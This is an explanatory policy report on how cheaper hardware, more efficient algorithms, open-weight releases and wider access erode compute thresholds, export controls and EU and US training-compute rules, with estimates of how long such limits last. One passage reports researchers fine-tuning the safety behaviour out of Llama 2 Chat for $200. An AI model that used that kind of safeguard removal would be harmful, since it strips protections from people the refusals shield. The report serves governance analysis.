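# How far limits on AI compute and capabilities are eroded by other trends

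## What is limited, and which trends work against the limits

Governments and AI companies limit artificial intelligence in several ways. The European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The United States restricts which chips firms may sell to China. Developers keep some models to themselves or offer them only through a service they control. Some proposals would have states cap the size of training runs by treaty, or have the leading companies slow down. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper and methods improve every year, mostly for commercial reasons unrelated to the limits. How much these trends weaken each limit depends on quantities that researchers can partly measure, including computation.

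### Training a model and running it

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, a developer runs a program that shows it data and adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total FLOP for a training run to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, FLOP per second, which measures a chip's performance, is the car's speed.

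*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's duties begin. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely work at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $7 million and 10²⁶ FLOP $70 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for the newer H100 chip, which they call rather optimistic, and they exclude salaries and all computation other than the final large run.

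Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power per use than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Across all users, however, inference uses more computing power than training. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. Training is easier to control because it happens at a few large, conspicuous sites, but that advantage disappears once copies of the trained model are in circulation.

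Training compute and inference compute are also partly interchangeable. A developer can let a model reason at length before it answers, or ask it the same question many times and keep the best result. Either way, a smaller training run plus more inference compute can achieve the same results as a larger training run.

### Why compute became a target of policy

Regulators are interested in training compute because it correlates, though loosely, with what a model can do. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, but less smoothly. For example, early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Greater capability tends to bring greater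 risk, though risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Because none of these correlations is strict, Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and recommend using it only as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

Compute is also much easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Thousands of chips in one building draw a great deal of power and are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and calculate their output. Very few firms supply them. When the paper was written, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines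 that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy a published one, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is just as easy to copy once its weights are public.

### Compute, access and capability

A rule can limit physical compute, either by restricting the chips themselves, as export controls do, or by restricting the number of operations someone may perform on them, as a cap on training runs does. A rule can also limit access to a model, in which case the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, decides who may send requests, and can refuse some requests or close an account. Or a rule can target capability itself, meaning what any model in certain hands is able to do.

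Rule-makers nearly always want to limit capability, but it is harder to write into a rule than compute or access because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Most limits therefore apply to compute or access, on the assumption that this will also limit capability. This makes them vulnerable, because the capability developers can get from a fixed amount of compute can keep rising.

### Four opposing trends

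Hardware gets cheaper as manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip, design chips specifically for AI, and let them calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. The last change alone improved price-performance by up to a factor of ten, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Falling prices directly weaken limits that work by making large-scale computation expensive or scarce. If a rule instead sets a limit in FLOP and developers obey it, cheaper hardware doesn't change what they can build within the limit, but more developers can afford to reach it, so the regulator has more of them to watch.

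Better model designs, training procedures and use of data are reducing the compute needed for a given result. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match one well-known 2012 model fell by 97.7% in seven years. For recent AI systems, Barnett reports estimates of a threefold to sixtyfold reduction every year. After the main training run, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually costs around 1% as much as the original run. Together with cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms cut the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

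Some developers publish the weights of their models. Whoever downloads an open-weight model gets the product of a large training run without paying for one, so a limit on training compute does not restrict them. Publication is also irreversible, because people can keep copies. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Users can remove the developer's safeguards too. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used one graphics chip and $200 to train the safety behaviour out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

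Chips and access to models are spreading. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider. People without AI hardware use strong models through apps and programming interfaces, though the operator keeps some control. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that developers now compress capable models to run on consumer machines, and that users make models considerably more powerful by adding tools and memory. The training thresholds in force or proposed in the EU, the US and the UK impose no obligations on any of this.

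### Erosion, evasion, leakage and lag

A limit erodes when it loses effect because of trends that were not meant to undermine it. Evasion is deliberate breach or avoidance, as when a smuggler relabels a crate of chips or a firm hides a training run. Heim and Koessler make the same distinction when they describe gains in algorithmic efficiency as "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ, since customs officers and auditors can reduce smuggling but can do nothing about a published training method.

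Some responses to limits fall between evasion and progress that would have happened anyway. Sastry and colleagues expect that denying someone chips strengthens their incentive to use larger numbers of weaker ones and, in the long run, to build a separate supply chain. They also think that scrutiny above a compute threshold could encourage research into efficient algorithms, although the commercial incentive for such research is already very strong. A laboratory that develops a more efficient method because it could not buy enough chips has broken no rule, and it might have wanted the method anyway.

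A hypothetical example illustrates two more terms, leakage and capability lag. Northland bans its firms from selling AI chips to Southland, whose companies would otherwise have bought 100,000 of them. Those companies instead rent 30,000 equivalent chips located in a third country. The leakage is 30%, the share of the ban's intended effect lost because the companies got the same compute by a route the ban does not cover. Now suppose Northland's best model scored 60 on a test in January and Southland's best model reaches 60 in October. Southland's capability lag is nine months, whatever Northland's newest model scores by then.

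The effect of the ban is the nine-month lag minus whatever lag Southland would have had without the ban. If Southland would have trailed by six months with all the chips it wanted, the ban accounts for three months. The effect of a real limit is much harder to establish than the lag, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the limit.

### Absolute and relative effects

A limit can have an absolute or a relative effect on a capability, such as finding serious flaws in software without human help. The effect is absolute as long as nobody covered by the limit reaches the capability, and relative as long as those covered stay behind the leader. Sastry and colleagues conclude that how much efficiency gains undermine compute governance largely depends on which of these effects matters more.

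Pilz and colleagues built a simple model that shows how the two can come apart. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b = f_h(i) operations at the current price of hardware. Those operations yield a performance p = f_a(b) with the current algorithms, so that p = f_a(f_h(i)). As hardware and algorithms improve, both functions rise, and two things happen at once. A given performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given investment buys more performance, the performance effect. (Both terms come from Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had applied them to the amount of data that training requires.)

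Their illustration follows three developers with fixed budgets. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The biggest investor can after one round of progress, a mid-sized company after two, and an individual after three. By then the biggest investor has moved far beyond X. If a limit keeps the mid-sized company's compute budget small, by the second round it no longer prevents the company from reaching X (its absolute effect), but it still keeps the company behind the biggest investor (its relative effect).

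The model is conceptual, with no measured slopes. It assumes that everyone gets the same improvements and uses only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Leaders who raise their spending or keep their methods secret pull further ahead. Followers catch up where performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. When a model's weights are published, followers can use it without training their own.

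The effect a government should want depends on the harm it fears. In software security a lead is useful, because a defender with the better model can find and repair flaws before others learn to exploit them. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its wide reproduction a critical period, and want governments to use it to prepare. A lead may help less in biology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. In that case the absolute effect is what matters. It is also what matters under a cap that applies to every developer, because there is no permitted leader for the others to trail. Barnett analyses such a regime, which therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as large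 training runs.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

A short calculation gives the lifetime of an absolute effect. Suppose that K needs R FLOP of training compute today, that the rule allows C, which is less than R, and that the need falls by a factor a each year. After t years the need is R/aᵗ. The limit stops excluding K when this has fallen to C, which happens after

t = ln(R/C) / ln(a) years.

With R = 10²⁶, C = 10²⁵ and a = 3, that is ln(10)/ln(3) = 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years.

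The same number also measures a relative effect, the covered developer's lag behind a leader outside the limit. Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, the covered developer trains with 10²⁵, and both benefit equally from better algorithms. The covered developer then reaches K, and every later capability, 2.1 years after the leader could, for as long as the tenfold difference in compute lasts. Once it reaches K, it is no longer excluded from that capability, but it is still as far behind the leader as before. If the leader also enlarges its training runs each year, the lag grows.

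Lowering the cap tenfold, to 10²⁴, adds only another 2.1 years. The delay depends heavily on the rate of progress. At a = 60, the top of the range that Barnett reports, the original cap excludes K for less than seven months. If the limit restricts a developer's budget instead of its FLOP count, cheaper hardware also shortens the delay. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of price-performance every 2.1 years for AI chips, a factor of about 1.39 a year. Multiplying a by that factor shortens the 2.1-year delay to about 1.6 years.

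All of this assumes that a stays constant, that the compute needed to reach K has no floor, and that the regulator never revises C. It also assumes that the covered developer learns of each improvement immediately and has the skill to use it. Secrecy among the leaders would slow that developer down. If the compute it needs to reach K fell only by half each year, the exclusion would last 3.3 years.

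The formula also treats training compute as the only way to reach K, which is probably its weakest point. Ansari suggests, without giving a measurement, that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training FLOP when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ when it can reason longer or try repeatedly. If this held for K, the training compute required would be below the 10²⁵ cap from the start, and the cap would never have excluded K. A developer who publishes the weights of a model with K also ends the exclusion completely, whatever the value of a.

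## How fast a given capability gets cheaper

How long a fixed limit blocks a capability depends mostly on *a*, the factor by which the training compute required for that capability falls each year. Estimates of *a* range from about 3 to about 60, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities. Limits based on cost also depend on the price of computation, and the number of people who can use a capability depends on the cost of running a trained model.

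### Hardware

The price of computation falls more slowly, and estimates of the rate agree fairly well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the research institute Epoch AI for the estimate that price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is consistent with Heim and Koessler's figure of about 1.4 times a year.

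At these rates, the price of a training run falls tenfold in seven to nine years. If hardware were the only thing improving, a developer limited to a tenth of the budget a capability now requires would have to wait that long to reach it.

### The compute required for a fixed result

Algorithms have improved faster than hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports the 97.7% reduction for image classifiers, a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 per year. Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. Pilz and colleagues also cite an extension of the series to 2022, in which the compute requirement halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 per year.

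Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the performance target. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy threshold. Early models could reach an easy threshold just by using more compute, which makes later algorithmic improvements look small.

The usual estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted an equation to data on 230 models, 103 of them transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The equation predicts each model's loss from its size, training data and date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates threefold progress with a model that took 10,000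 H100 chips to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

That figure is widely used but highly uncertain. An Epoch AI literature review, using updated data, gives it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it omits gains from later fine-tuning and from training models to reason. The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. The review's author, who helped produce the estimate, calls this assumption clearly false and reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

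A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, usually become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho and colleagues therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability grows. They then related capability C to training compute F:

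C = k ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute required for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Three families met this requirement, all from Meta and with four models each: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

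Because k sits in an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. With b rising by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 (the value for Llama 2) gives a reduction of 4.5 times a year, and a k of 0.12 (Llama 3.1) gives 12. The gap widened when Ho and colleagues also re-estimated b for each family. The reduction was then 5 and 4 times a year for the first two families and 20 for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. They distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

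### Catching up with a level already reached

Frontier progress is how far better methods would carry the leading developers if their compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is how much less compute a follower needs to do something a leader has already done. Catching up can go faster because the follower knows the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is the one to use when estimating how long a limit will hold back a capability that already exists, while the frontier rate is a better estimate for one that nobody has reached yet.

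The direct way to measure catch-up is to track how fast the least training compute used to reach a given capability level falls over time. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it falls by a factor of 16 a year at the median capability level. Epoch AI lists this result with an overall guess of 20 and an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A weighted average of the same slopes gives 57, close to the figure of 60 at the top of Barnett's range. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and got estimates from 2 to 400, with a central value of 10, but considered it less reliable than their main approach.

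With so few models at each capability level, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate of how fast compute requirements fall. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold reduction each month would compound to a 5¹²-fold reduction over a year, or more than 200-million-fold.

Critics of the sixtyfold figure argue that it relies on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next model to match either one was therefore bound to look very efficient. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 at a similar level, with a far smaller estimated training run, and that gap is too large to reflect a week of progress in methods. Removing both models lowers the weighted average from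 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16. The objection is a good reason to prefer the median, but catch-up progress is still well above 3 without the two models.

Other biases remain. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many of them replace some training compute with inference compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Under a rule that counts only training FLOP, the whole saving in training compute would count as erosion.

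The Epoch AI essay's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One check gives a lower figure of 2 to 5, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. At that rate, the language model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. The Epoch AI essay offers two explanations. One is that training data has improved, because developers now filter it heavily, pay specialist firms for more and generate some of it with other models. The other is that some innovations save proportionally more compute in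 larger training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on scale. Its experiments compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network common in language modelling before transformers. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly easy loss target, 29 times as efficient at a harder one, and about 77 times as efficient at the amounts of compute typical of 2017. Other changes, such as the choice between two standard procedures for adjusting the weights, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

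Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold since the LSTM, according to Epoch AI. Most of it comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The older *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with only about a fifth of nine years' gains. The experiments behind the curves stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the result at 10²³ depends on a very long extrapolation.

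If the finding holds, some of the measured progress came from developers enlarging their runs, which gave them efficiency gains that small runs don't get. A developer under a fixed FLOP cap could not do that, so the capability available under the cap would rise more slowly than the headline rates. The gains from better data may not depend on scale in the same way. The Epoch AI essay points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

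### What the disagreement means for a limit

The table applies the formula for a limit's lifetime to a developer that has a tenth of the compute a capability requires today. The last column assumes that the limit fixes the developer's budget and that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | Lifetime of a FLOP cap | Lifetime of a budget limit |
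|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 25 months | 19 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 13 months |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median | 10 months | 9 months |
| 60 times | Catch-up, weighted average (rounded) | 7 months | 6 months |

A regulator who reviewed a cap every two years would act just in time at the threefold rate and fourteen months late at the sixteenfold rate. The uncertainty within a single estimate is as large as the gap between these rates. Under Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times a year, the FLOP cap would last between 7 and 40 months, and at the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range it would never lose its effect.

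### The price of running a fixed capability

Once a model exists, access to its capability depends on the cost of using it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and newer models often use many more tokens per answer, so the paper multiplies each price by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark.

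Among the models offering the best combination of price and score, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, was 4.7, but the interval of 0.7 to 32 is wide enough that the price may not have fallen. Prices fell faster for higher GPQA scores, by a factor of 31 a year in the top band and 1.7 in the bottom band.

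To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which face strong competition because any provider can host them. Among these models, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA and 4.7 on AIME. Assuming hardware costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of roughly 3 a year. Using 1.3 for hardware instead would leave about 3.5, a small difference given the uncertainty intervals.

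Meanwhile, running the best available model on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because each new record took larger models and longer reasoning. So someone with a small budget can more easily afford last year's capabilities but is losing access to the newest ones.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, finds much slower declines. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), so a given capability became about 1.7 times cheaper annually. All of that decline came in 2025.

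Zhu could not establish that the cost per completed task has fallen at constant capability. The test is weak because it applies token counts from a single mid-2026 measurement to all earlier months and includes only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier studied by Emberson and Roodman (2026). Zhu reports their estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

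The studies disagree partly because they track different prices. Zhu's main index averages over everything on sale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow the best offers. The best offers matter more for erosion, since anyone who wants a capability can choose the cheapest model that has it. But even Zhu's lowest prices fell slowly. The lowest price per token fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by about 2.3 among those above the 75th percentile. The steep declines of 2024 and 2025 may have slowed, though seven flat months are too few to be sure.

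Zhu also found signs of contamination in six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the capability scale, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the distances between them, and under one statistical treatment the estimated annual price decline dropped from 59% to 32%. Contamination could also distort Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate, because it too depends on distances along a benchmark scale.

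### Do the largest investors stay ahead?

In Pilz and colleagues' model, falling costs widen access to AI capabilities but also let the largest investors build more capable models, so they stay ahead. These investors have also raised their spending faster than others. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, a factor of four a year.

That growth adds to a follower's lag. Suppose a developer must stay at 10²⁵ FLOP while the leader quadruples its runs every year, and both benefit equally from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, the follower falls almost seven months further behind each year. If efficiency rises sixteenfold annually, the follower still falls four months further behind each year. The follower keeps gaining capabilities, but it reaches each new one after a longer delay than the last.

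A lead can be worth more than the difference in performance suggests. Some abilities appear abruptly as models improve, and Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to be the only ones with these abilities for a time. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as automated trading or litigation, a slightly better model may take most of the rewards.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a different conclusion. They argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that models made on small budgets, which they call meek models, will approach the best ones. They start from a published scaling law for the loss L of a model trained with C FLOP:

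L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. In the example, one developer always spends $1,000 on training, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. The other also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8.

At first the leader's loss falls faster than the follower's, but the gap narrows as both losses approach the floor of 1.7. With these values, the gap peaks at 0.20 units of loss after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the follower. After ten years the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap is only about 0.09. The gap peaks sooner if algorithmic progress is faster, after about 2.4 years at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate. Under an older scaling law with weaker returns to compute, it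 peaks after about ten years.

The result assumes that both developers get the same algorithmic gains, which would be false if the largest gains appear only in large runs. It also assumes that loss is a good guide to useful capability. Gundlach and colleagues defend this second assumption with a broad knowledge test on which scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so differences between models first grow and then shrink. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row.

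They also say the argument may fail because it assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error or on data that other models generate, which can teach skills beyond those in the text. The argument may also fail in adversarial settings, where a tiny difference in average loss can hide a weakness that an opponent exploits.

### Evidence for and against convergence

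The first data that Gundlach and colleagues examined, from 2025, were mixed. On a harder version of the knowledge test, the gap between the best score overall and the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly. For models of limited size, a rough stand-in for limited training compute, the gap was constant or widening. Good models were getting cheaper to use, but the data gave little sign that developers with small training budgets were catching up.

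The results of Ho and colleagues suggest that developers with constant training compute or a constant training budget fall further behind the best models. On the study's scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, while better algorithms alone would have given a developer with constant compute about 0.3. Hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year adds only about 0.06 for a developer with a constant budget. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain (from 0.1 to 0.5), so the gap might be growing very slowly.

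The evidence on running costs varies by task. *The Price of Progress* found that the best GPQA score available under a fixed price cap levelled off while the best score at any price kept rising. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, cheap models improved about as fast as expensive ones. A model that cost ten cents to run on AIME matched what a one-dollar model had achieved about three months earlier. The tasks may differ because mathematics and coding gained more from trial-and-error training, which does not directly raise the cost of each answer.

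Prices through July 2026 fit convergence better. By one of Zhu's estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much per token in the year to early 2025, and 1.9 times as much in the year to July 2026. This estimate again concerns people who buy access to models. It compares prices per token rather than per finished task, so it may understate what the extra capability costs them.

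The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they measure a lead differently. In the example from *Meek Models*, the follower's lag in months keeps growing, but the gap in loss eventually shrinks because the leader gains less and less from each additional month. The lag in months matters most if a government wants the limit to give it time to prepare. If it wants its own systems to outperform a rival's, a growing lag may help little once the models are nearly equal at the task.

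## Training-compute thresholds in law

Some laws impose extra duties on developers whose training compute crosses a threshold. These developers must inform the authorities, assess and reduce risks, or report serious incidents, but none of the laws forbids a training run. If the threshold stops matching the models lawmakers had in mind, officials either miss models they wanted to watch or spend time on models that no longer need watching.

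### Duties above the threshold

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft.

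The law places a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is that capable, unless the developer shows otherwise. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to its requests about safety measures, according to a news report by Arab48 (*قانون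 الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Receiving a request does not mean that a company has a model above the threshold.

American thresholds are ten times higher than the European Union's. President Biden set the first in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. Some states have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
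|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report large training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
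| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Counting the FLOP

In the EU, a developer has to estimate a model's compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for many large language models:

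C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the heavier duties apply. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

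The training-compute total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards that data. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so the low-precision arithmetic that made hardware cheaper doesn't lower a developer's total and makes 10²⁵ FLOP quicker to reach.

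*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that most published estimates of a model's compute cover only the final pre-training run, so they can be lower than the total that counts under the law. Officials also have to rely on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute.

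### More models above the threshold

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies were making models with systemic risk in December 2024, and a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission described the threshold as an initial setting that would single out the most advanced models.

Rising budgets have since made training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP less exceptional. If the compute used in the largest runs doubles every six months, a threshold equal to today's largest run will be one sixty-fourth of the largest run three years from now. Developers well behind the leaders will by then be crossing it too.

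*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed training-compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning estimated the total compute that will be available for AI, then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals), with the number growing faster each year. They think their central estimates are closer to a lower bound because their database includes only notable models.

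Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Reaching the bottom of the forecast range would require adding about 20 models a year, and reaching the top would require nearly 80. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. That estimate is consistent with the forecast but too vague to show which end of the range is more likely.

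The legal count of models will probably be lower than the researchers' count, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, including later versions with new names. Five products that a developer releases from the same base therefore count as one model.

Even so, the work could outgrow the staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit were still that size in 2028, the forecast would mean roughly three to eight models per person. Many of those models would be far from the most advanced, which would leave officials less time for the leading ones.

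Compute thresholds also burden companies. France and Germany have asked the EU to raise its threshold to relieve their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms, by contrast, can let a model reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, about two and a half years before Bertuzzi's article of April 2026. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 took about 6 × 10²³ by April 2026. If it falls tenfold each year, the same capability took about 3 × 10²², below even the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

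Whether this is a failure depends on what the EU wants the threshold to do. The Commission says "most advanced" is not a fixed level of capability, and it expects the level to rise. By that standard, a new model that matches a 2023 model using less compute needs no special scrutiny. But if lawmakers want to limit a dangerous capability regardless of how far other models advance, the new model needs as much scrutiny as the original.

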